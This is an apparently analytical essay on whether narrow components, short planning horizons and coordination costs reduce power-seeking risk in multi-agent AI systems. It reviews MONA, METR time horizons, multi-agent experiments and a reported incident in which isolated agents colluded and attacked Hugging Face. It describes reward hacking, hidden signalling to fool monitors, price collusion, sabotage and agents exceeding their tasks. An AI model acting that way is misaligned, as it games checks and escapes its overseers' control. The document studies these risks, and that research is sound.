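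A component that is narrow by assignment could do other work, but its instructions and permissions keep it to one job. Those controls have to improve as the model does. A component that is narrow by ability can't do the other work, so its operators don't have to guess how it would use extra access for that work, and new instructions wouldn't give it the missing ability.

In the grid system, the engineers could assign the same measuring task to a small model or a general language model. The small model would turn meter readings into a single number, the share of homes with power. It could get the number wrong, but it would have no way to suggest a break-in. The language model would read the meters and write a report. If the engineers' notes mentioned the university's idle computers, the language model could recommend using them. If it also had permission to run code, it might try to use them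 itself.

More components must also go wrong when each one is narrow. Suppose a break-in requires a planner to propose it, an evaluator to approve it and an executor to carry it out, and each does so on 1 night in 100. If these events are independent, all three happen on the same night only 1 night in a million. If the system instead has ten general components, each with the skills and access to carry out a break-in alone, and each independently tries on 1 night in 100, at least one will try on about 1 night in 10 (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

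The first figure understates the risk for a system that searches for high-scoring plans. An evaluator that scores only restored supply will favour the break-in whenever the planner proposes it, so it provides no independent protection. But engineers can still rely on an executor that cannot break in. With ten general components, they would have to restrict the access of all ten and recheck those restrictions whenever they replaced a model with a more capable one.

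## Whether short planning horizons lower the risk

The benefits of seeking power usually come late. Someone who wants to control a company, for example, first has to win money, votes or trust. A *myopic* system has a short planning horizon, so only the near consequences of an action affect its choices, and it has little reason to start seeking power. Drexler's argument about bounded tasks already depended on this, because a lasting break-in helped the grid system only if it gave weight to later storms.

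### How discounting changes the sums

A common way to model impatience is to multiply a reward's value by a number γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A reward of 3 that arrives after k steps is then worth 3γᵏ now. Giving up 1 now to get it is worthwhile for the system when 3γᵏ is more than 1.

With γ at 0.9, the payoff is worth about 1.05 now if it is ten steps away and 0.94 if it is eleven, so the system will give up 1 unit of reward now for a payoff up to ten steps away. With γ at 0.5, the payoff is worth 1.5 if it is one step away and 0.75 if it is two, so the system will do this only if the payoff comes at the next step.

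The same sum applies to the grid system and its winter of storms. The lasting break-in lowered the score by 1 and added 0.3 for every storm, including the current one. If each storm counts for γ times the one before, the additions over a long winter approach 0.3/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, that limit is 3, which is more than the 1 lost, so the system breaks in. With a γ of 0.5 the limit is only 0.6, so the system does not break in, however many storms follow.

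Discounting never reduces a later gain to zero. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, a payoff of 2,000 ten steps away is worth about 2 today. A fixed cut-off is stricter, since a system that ignores everything after the fifth step will ignore that payoff however large it is. But the designers have to decide how long a step lasts, and a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. Carlsmith makes this point, and adds that the length of time "short enough to be safe" may change as systems become able to do more in a given time. He also notes that a system might interfere with its own clock.

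Carlsmith thinks myopia, meaning a short planning horizon, might lower the risk. A long horizon can give a system reason to make a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until people deploy it, and a myopic system is more likely to give up power once it no longer needs it. He has two doubts about relying on this. First, people want long-term work done, such as running factories, managing experiments and pursuing political aims. Myopic systems could do parts of that work while people connected the parts, but competition would push firms to automate more and more of it. Second, developers mostly search for systems that perform well, without setting their objectives directly. If developers reward success on tasks with many sequential steps, they will probably get systems that care about later steps, whether or not they want them. But Carlsmith also notes that myopia is a fairly coarse property,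 so it may be easier to produce and check than most other properties.

He thinks a myopic system could write a long-term plan as a sub-task. If so, a collection of such systems could have a long planning horizon even if each component has a short one.

### One step ahead, with a far-sighted evaluator

Suppose a component chooses only its next action. It can earn 1 point now and reach a state worth nothing, or earn 0 points now and reach a state worth 10. An evaluator that counts only immediate points scores these actions at 1 and 0, so the component chooses the first.

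Now the engineers replace the evaluator with one that adds the long-run value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. The scores become 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the component gives up the immediate point. The engineers haven't changed the chooser, which still compares two scores, one for each possible next action.

The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

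V(s) = the largest value, over the available actions a, of r(s, a) + γV(s′)

V(s) is the long-run value of state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in s, and s′ is the next state. If chance affects the next state, V(s′) becomes an average. When the evaluator's values satisfy this equation, a system that always takes the action with the best one-step total does as well as one that compares every possible sequence of actions to the end, so it can follow a long plan that isn't written down anywhere.

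The evaluator doesn't have to look far ahead to learn these values either. Suppose a corridor of states has no rewards along the way, the last state is worth 10, and the evaluator starts by valuing all the others at 0. The first round of updates raises the value of the state before the last to 9, the second raises the one before that to 8.1, and the third raises the one before that to 7.3. Each update compares a state only with its neighbour, yet after ten rounds the evaluator values a state ten steps from the end at about 3.5.

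The evaluator can also lengthen the horizon even when its estimates are badly wrong. In the choice between 1 point now and a state worth 10, the component gives up the immediate point as long as the evaluator values that state at more than about 1.1.

AlphaGo's value network is a real evaluator of this kind. A program that used it to pick the legal move with the highest estimated chance of winning would look only one move ahead, but it would be playing for a result that might be a hundred moves away.

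In the grid system, the planner might propose only the next switch to open, and the executor might open only that switch, while the system as a whole worked towards next month's results. To find the system's planning horizon, an engineer would have to check how far into the future the evaluator's score extends.

### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used almost the same arrangement to make systems safer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. If the reward is imperfect, the system may learn to *hack* it, scoring highly in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, while others need at least two steps that only work together, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. The longer hacks are harder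 for people to notice.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these longer hacks because it gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. It trains the system to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future. The rating takes the place of γV(s′) in the Bellman equation. In ordinary training, the estimate of the future comes from what happened later. In MONA, the overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what happened, so the training doesn't reward a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

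Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if every test of a prime-number checker used a prime, a program that always answered "yes" would pass. This model scored well on its own tests but badly on a better set it had not seen. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the better set. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to have room to improve.

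In another environment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though it never mentioned nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

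A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model hid the information. The model also hid it in one run where the researchers had reversed the penalty by mistake, so the penalty may not explain the behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The last environment was a small grid on which a simple program pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw the first box go in. Each box in the hole earned 1 point, and each move subtracted 0.01. A program with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. A program with a horizon of one step and accurate ratings from the overseer pushed in only one box, as the designers wanted.

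In all three cases the compared systems received the same rewards, so the shorter horizon is a convincing explanation of the difference. However, two of the environments had only two steps, and none offered the system money, computers or access that it could keep. Blocking the camera is a form of tampering, much like altering the meters in the grid example. The experiments are evidence that a short horizon can prevent tampering that takes several steps. They are relevant to power-seeking only because the same reasoning about later rewards applies to it.

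A system trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who could not see why the move was good would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough for now.

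MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. It removes only an incentive that comes from this training, so a system that had picked up long-term aims elsewhere could still pursue them.

### When the overseer is another component

An assembled system could use an AI component as its overseer, and that component might be faulty. How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's ratings in the box-pushing task. The program then needed a longer horizon to do well, but even when the errors were large, the researchers could find a horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

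A consistent bias in the overseer's ratings is worse. Suppose the grid's overseer has learned from old records that extra computing power helps all winter. For a single storm, breaking into the university's computers has an immediate score of −0.7. The overseer rates the later benefit at 2.7, the value of 0.3 for each later storm with γ at 0.9. The total is 2, so a component that considers only tonight's action breaks in for a benefit that arrives over months. A person who read the same plan would probably reject it. Training one step at a time is therefore only as safe as the overseer's judgement of what is useful. Farquhar and colleagues also show formally that their method leaves the system an incentive to influence the overseer's rating of its current action.

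In the loan task, one overseer looked reasonable but failed. It was a second model, not trained further, that made the loan decision from the first model's rewritten application. Its decision served as the approval rating. The first model soon learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the second model responded to the tone. Each training step was still myopic, but the rating now depended on an outcome, the loan decision.

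Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally. An overseer who asks whether the action looks useful for the system to continue the task allows more strategies and is still fairly safe. Delegating the judgement to better forecasters is riskier. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without reporting the problem. The approval that depends most on outcomes comes from an overseer who waits for the real result and rewards the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

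Most useful assembled planners would be near that far end. In the chain of shops, the measurer's reports let the system recover from a mistaken prediction, but they also brought real outcomes into the score, which MONA must exclude. Designers who want both protection and recovery could have people review each correction before the evaluator uses it, but this would slow the system.

### Carrying out a long plan

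Even a system with a long planning horizon can fail to carry out a long plan, because any step can go wrong. If a plan needs all 100 of its steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This chance of failure gives some protection against an elaborate attempt to gain power.

Voting can remove much of the error that accumulates over many steps. Suppose three components, each wrong 1 percent of the time, answer each step independently and the system acts on the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two components are, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. All 100 steps then go right about 97 percent of the time. A million-step task would still almost certainly fail, since about 300 steps would go wrong.

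Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stricter vote. They kept asking a language model for the next step until one answer had k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer for it to give, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Their task needed 1,048,575 steps. By this formula, the chance of getting all of them right is as follows.

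| Lead needed (k) | Model right 99% of the time | Model right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% |

When the model is right 99 percent of the time, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about a hundred times less likely. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

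The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier research had found that leading models solved it reliably with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks and gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. Each call to the model was a separate agent that received the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The program discarded badly formatted or unusually long answers, because these tended to come from confused reasoning, and accepted a move only when it led by three votes. The system made no errors.

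The result depended on the agents' mistakes being mostly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting because the model often misread which disk was on top. If it had misread the position more than half the time, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win. For example, if a model is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three votes is right about 35 percent of the time.

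### Long execution without long planning

Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the agents did not have to work it out. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Meyerson and colleagues supplied this to separate following a plan from thinking of one. The experiment is strong evidence that many small calls to a modest model can execute a very long procedure, but it provides no evidence of a long planning horizon, because no part of the system compared moves by what they would lead to later.

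Changing the goal would show whether the agents were planning or only following a rule. If the prompts gave the second peg as the destination but kept the same rule, agents that followed the rule would still move all 20 disks to the third peg. A planner would notice that the rule no longer achieved the goal.

Meyerson and colleagues tested something slightly closer to planning in a later experiment on multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95 percent accuracy on six-digit pairs. The agents found their own decomposition here, but arithmetic has exact answers and gives agents nothing to gain by acting in the outside world.

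One argument for splitting work into tiny steps is that it makes AI safer, since each agent sees little, influences little and can be a small model. These limits make it hard for an agent to form a scheme of its own, but equally hard for it to notice that the procedure it was given is harmful. The risk therefore depends on who or what writes the procedure.

It is unclear how much real work suits this method. The voting method treated answers as the same only if they matched exactly, which is easy when each answer names a disk and two pegs but hard when each answer is a letter to a regulator. Breaking into a network has no single right next step, and a failed attempt may alert the engineers. But many real plans survive a few mistakes, so the 37 percent figure is too pessimistic for a system that can notice an error and try again.

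### How long a task models can complete

The best-known measurements on less artificial tasks come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. The study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

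Later models have gone well beyond this. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the new model at about 16 hours.

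Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard for a plan that must not fail. The length of task a model can complete falls steeply when the standard rises. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's limit was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, the second figure would have been about 93 minutes. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for it than others of the same length.

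METR describes the same unevenness in GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting among copies of the model could help only on the tasks with mixed results. To complete the tasks it always fails, an assembled system would need a component with abilities the model lacks.

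Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses limitations that METR itself lists, including that a program can score every task and that no task involves dealing with other agents. Tasks without other agents leave out much of what components in an assembled system have to do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that models manage far shorter pieces of real research. He finds that OpenAI's internal figure at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

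METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, so even a perfectly accurate figure would not measure how far ahead a model plans. The model itself usually works several times faster. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one separately. A Towers of Hanoi puzzle can take a million steps that depend on one another, but it isn't a long task in human time either, because a programmer could write a short program to solve it.

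A model's planning horizon can be shorter or longer than the tasks it completes. One model might spend the equivalent of 16 hours repairing software by fixing whichever error message appears next, without planning beyond it. Another might spend a minute on an email to win a favour it will need in a year. The second model does far less work, but it has the longer planning horizon and is more worrying.

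An experimenter could measure a system's planning horizon with Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, by changing a distant consequence of the system's actions and checking whether its behavior changes. For example, the grid's engineers could tell the system on some nights that any access it gains will expire by morning, and on others that it will last all winter. If the system tried to break in only when the access would last, its choices would depend on consequences over the whole winter, even if each of its components considered only one action at a time.

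## Whether the need to coordinate lowers the risk

An assembled system that can plan over a whole winter still needs its components to coordinate to carry out the plan. Coordination can go badly wrong in large organisations, so the need for it might make a divided system safer than a single agent.

Components can work together on a task that people have assigned. If they do this badly, the whole system can do less, whether its aims are good or bad. Components might also *collude*, or coordinate against the purposes of the people who run them. For example, the grid system's evaluator might learn to overlook the planner's break-ins. A system whose components worked together well but could not collude would be useful and fairly safe. It is unclear whether anyone can build one, because teamwork and collusion use the same skills of exchanging messages, dividing work and knowing when to trust a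 reply.

### Where teams beat single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine language models and six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone or in one of four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. The agents in a *decentralised* team debate each other, and a *hybrid* team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget of *tokens* (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

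The table shows a single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the rate was for two kinds of team, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
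| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent, and the benefit of a team depended almost entirely on the task. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies the firm's operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

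An attempt to gain power could include work that is easy to divide, such as searching a thousand computers for a weak password, and work that is not, such as winning an official's trust over several months.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the software and command-line tests, but the statistical evidence for it weakened when they accounted for similarities between results on the same task set. If the rule holds, better models reduce the need for teams on any given task, and people will mostly use teams for work that is still too hard for one agent.

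### What coordination costs

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Since the budget was fixed, tokens used for messages were not available for the task. The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns.

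Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures come from the agents' logs and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Failure rates differed less, at 53 percent for single agents, 54 percent for centralised teams and 63 percent for independent teams across all tasks. An orchestrator that checked the work therefore brought teams roughly level with single agents. It was particularly good at catching cases where an agent had ignored something established earlier, which occurred at a rate of 16 to 25 percent without a team and 8 percent with an orchestrator. Adding direct messages between agents, as hybrid teams do, raised the rate of misunderstandings and conflicting assignments from 1.8 percent in centralised teams to 12.4 percent.

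In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published a taxonomy of 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail, which Kim and colleagues used as a starting point. The failures fall into three groups: poor specification of the work, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Single agents can also receive a poor specification or fail to check their work, so some team failures don't come from the need to coordinate. Builders have commercial reasons to reduce such failures and can do so with clearer instructions and better checks, so it would be unwise to count on the failures as a lasting safeguard.

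Larger teams have more pairs of agents that might need to talk. Eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496, whereas an orchestrator with 31 workers needs only 31 connections. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured how many tokens teams of 1 to 32 agents used to build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while the total rose throughout. Wu and colleagues call team sizes around eight efficient, even though these teams use more tokens in total than smaller ones. For example, if one agent needed 80,000 tokens to build a website and each of eight agents needed 50,000, the team would use five times as many tokens as the single agent. The comparison of team sizes also didn't measure the quality of the software, so it doesn't show which size built the best applications.

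### Gains from a larger budget

Comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets is the right way to find out whether coordination itself helps. But someone who wants a hard task done may be willing to use a larger budget, and a team can use it faster than one agent can.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans a search and starts several agents to work on parts of it in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on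 the problem. This is compatible with the small average effect that Kim and colleagues found at equal budgets.

A later experiment, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), compared two ways of searching 15 software projects for security flaws. Independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code, while a group of 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (about three per million), and the coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million (about ten per million). However, roughly half of the 266 were in code that the independent agents had not been assigned to search. In the code that both groups covered, the two groups found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the coordinating agents' advantage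 therefore came from being able to decide where to search, although they also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

When agents search for flaws, one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together, and all of the games were bad. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and few made it into the game. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of their changes, but mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents managed to share files and combine the results. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, although separate roles had made Cursor's project work.

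The experiment shows that a limit on coordination can change quickly from one model to the next. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so their results may understate what a team of current models can do.

Sharing information may be a harder problem to solve. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that every agent knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. In 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A planner whose knowledge is divided among components might therefore never use what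 they jointly know, for example that a plan to gain influence would work.

### How AI teams differ from human ones

Human organisations face the same problems, and they need layers of managers partly because one person can supervise only a few others. An orchestrator can write to a hundred agents at once and read their replies within minutes, so it can deal directly with workers who would be several levels below the chief executive in a company, and fewer instructions get distorted on the way. But an orchestrator can take in only so much text at a time, and each report leaves out most of what its author saw. However, a builder can also copy an agent along with everything it has read so far, which a company can't do with an experienced employee.

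On the web-research task, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. A powerful orchestrator therefore may not achieve much through weak workers, even if it can reach all of them directly.

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits, so they need to explain less to each other, but they also repeat each other's mistakes. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity all kept requesting it over and over, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A human team would probably have tried more approaches. This similarity also weakens any safeguard that relies on independent judgement, including the voting that kept the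 Towers of Hanoi agents accurate.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Drexler argues in his 2019 report that people could use very capable systems safely without having to trust each one. Some systems could propose solutions and others could check them for faults, so a harmful proposal would get through only if the systems colluded. Designers can make collusion difficult by using varied systems, giving them separate tasks and not letting them share memory.

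The grid shows why this might work. Suppose the engineers add a checker and reward it for each break-in it finds in the planner's proposals. To collude, the checker would have to give up that reward in exchange for something else. If it keeps no memory and judges each plan separately, the planner can't reward it later for staying silent. The two would also need to agree on this without the engineers noticing.

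Adding participants also lowers the risk if they act independently. If ten checkers each have an independent 20 percent chance of reporting a planned break-in, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If they are ten copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 80 percent. Drexler's argument therefore depends on using varied systems, and a builder who saves money by using one model for every role loses much of the protection.

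Economists use a similar calculation for sellers who might fix prices. Suppose n sellers could jointly earn 12 points per round by keeping prices high. A seller who keeps to the arrangement earns 12/n in every round. One who charges slightly less takes nearly all 12 points once, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. With a discount factor of γ per round, keeping to the arrangement is worth

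(12/n) / (1 − γ),

which is more than 12 when γ is greater than 1 − 1/n. Three sellers can sustain the arrangement if γ is above about 0.67, but eight need a γ above 0.875. If there is only one round, cheating always pays. So short horizons, few repeated dealings and many participants should all make collusion harder, as Drexler's argument requires.

The usual reply is that sufficiently capable systems would find ways to cooperate anyway. They might hide signals in ordinary work, as one model did through its tone in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task. Copies of a model might not need signals, since each could expect the others to reason as it does. Shared memory and free communication, which Drexler's conditions restrict, also often make a team more useful, so competition will push firms to allow them.

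This reply is strongest when the systems are similar and share an aim. It is weaker when the systems are varied and have different tasks, because being able to cooperate does not give them a reason to.

### Cooperation and conflict between copies

Anthropic tested whether three to eight agents would fix prices in a simulated market. The agents had the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

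Removing the private channel was therefore not enough. But the experiment did not test all the conditions that Drexler recommends, because the agents dealt with each other repeatedly, had the same kind of task and could see each other's prices. They had also been asked to make money, so although their behavior hurt customers, it might have pleased the sellers' owners. It would be a further step for components to cooperate against the people who run them.

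Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that copies don't always cooperate. Three copies of a model had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

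Conflicting goals can thus make even identical copies work against each other, which supports Drexler's argument. But the sabotage would be a poor safeguard, and the newest model mostly overcame the conflict. In many of the successful runs, the copies explained the problem and asked a person to step in, so a model that is good at resolving such conflicts isn't necessarily willing to deceive its operators.

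### The Hugging Face incident

The largest test of these ideas was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

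Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from that group. The agents therefore looked for a general way to fool the program that scored their work, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and believed that the scorer would check their records for cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

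One agent became an orchestrator without being appointed. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point received work that could be traced to it. The agents developed rules for who controlled shared resources and for vetoing each other's actions. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

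Their coordination was flawed. Some agents overwrote others' work, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object before taking a risky step. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. But it also says it is hard to know how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR had to rely on AI agents to analyse most of the records, and it expects they made some errors it did not catch.

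Some agents helped the group even when they had nothing to gain. They ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts and left the results for agents that would keep running after they stopped. The price-fixing calculation would not predict this, because an agent about to finish has no future rewards to protect. The agents volunteered partly because many thought they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose. One agent abandoned an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

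OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that inclination arose because they generalised from this to unofficial channels. Training then rewarded some of the unofficial cooperation, and the more serious cases became more common as training went on. If OpenAI is right, teaching models to cooperate unintentionally made them more willing to collude.

The incident is only a partial test of Drexler's argument. The agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to share a memory, but they made one. They also lacked the variety he recommends, since METR estimates that about 95 percent of those in the attack ran on a single internal research model. Although their tasks differed, they all faced the same obstacle and were trying to get the same thing from the scorer. The incident is strong evidence that intending to isolate similar agents is not enough to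 stop them from coordinating. It is much weaker evidence about systems that are truly different and have nothing to gain from each other's success.

The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later tests, using the instructions and surrounding software of its public products reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

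All of these agents were general. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that ran most or all of the remaining agents. The agents were narrow only in that each was assigned one task and told how to solve it, and those instructions did not keep them to that task. The incident therefore gives little reason to expect collusion from components whose abilities are narrow. For example, the grid's small measuring model could not read a message board or decide to help another component.

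Using such models for some roles would not prevent the general components from colluding. A colluding planner and executor could still use the measurer's readings, and the measurer couldn't notice or report the collusion. A small model trained only to recognise break-ins would be more useful as a check. The planner couldn't persuade it to collude, but might still learn to describe a break-in in a way it doesn't recognise.

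## General capability in a network nobody designed as a whole

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, and most of them ran on a single model. Agents with different owners and different abilities could also come to depend on one another without anyone planning the network they form. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that general capability might first appear this way. They use the term *patchwork AGI* for a network that is general as a whole although none of its members is.

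### How the pieces would fit together

Agents in such a network would differ in their skills and in their *affordances*, meaning what their tools and permissions allow them to do. An agent that couldn't finish a task would delegate part of it to one that could. The DeepMind researchers give the example of four agents producing a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends in them.

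Agents from different firms can only do this if they can find one another and exchange requests in a common format. Companies have begun to publish shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI systems to sources of data. The network also needs a way to assign tasks, which could be an orchestrator like agent A or a system of prices. If few agents can read Japanese filings, those that can will charge more, which will encourage developers to build others. The network can gain a missing ability this way even if nobody has considered what it lacks as a whole.

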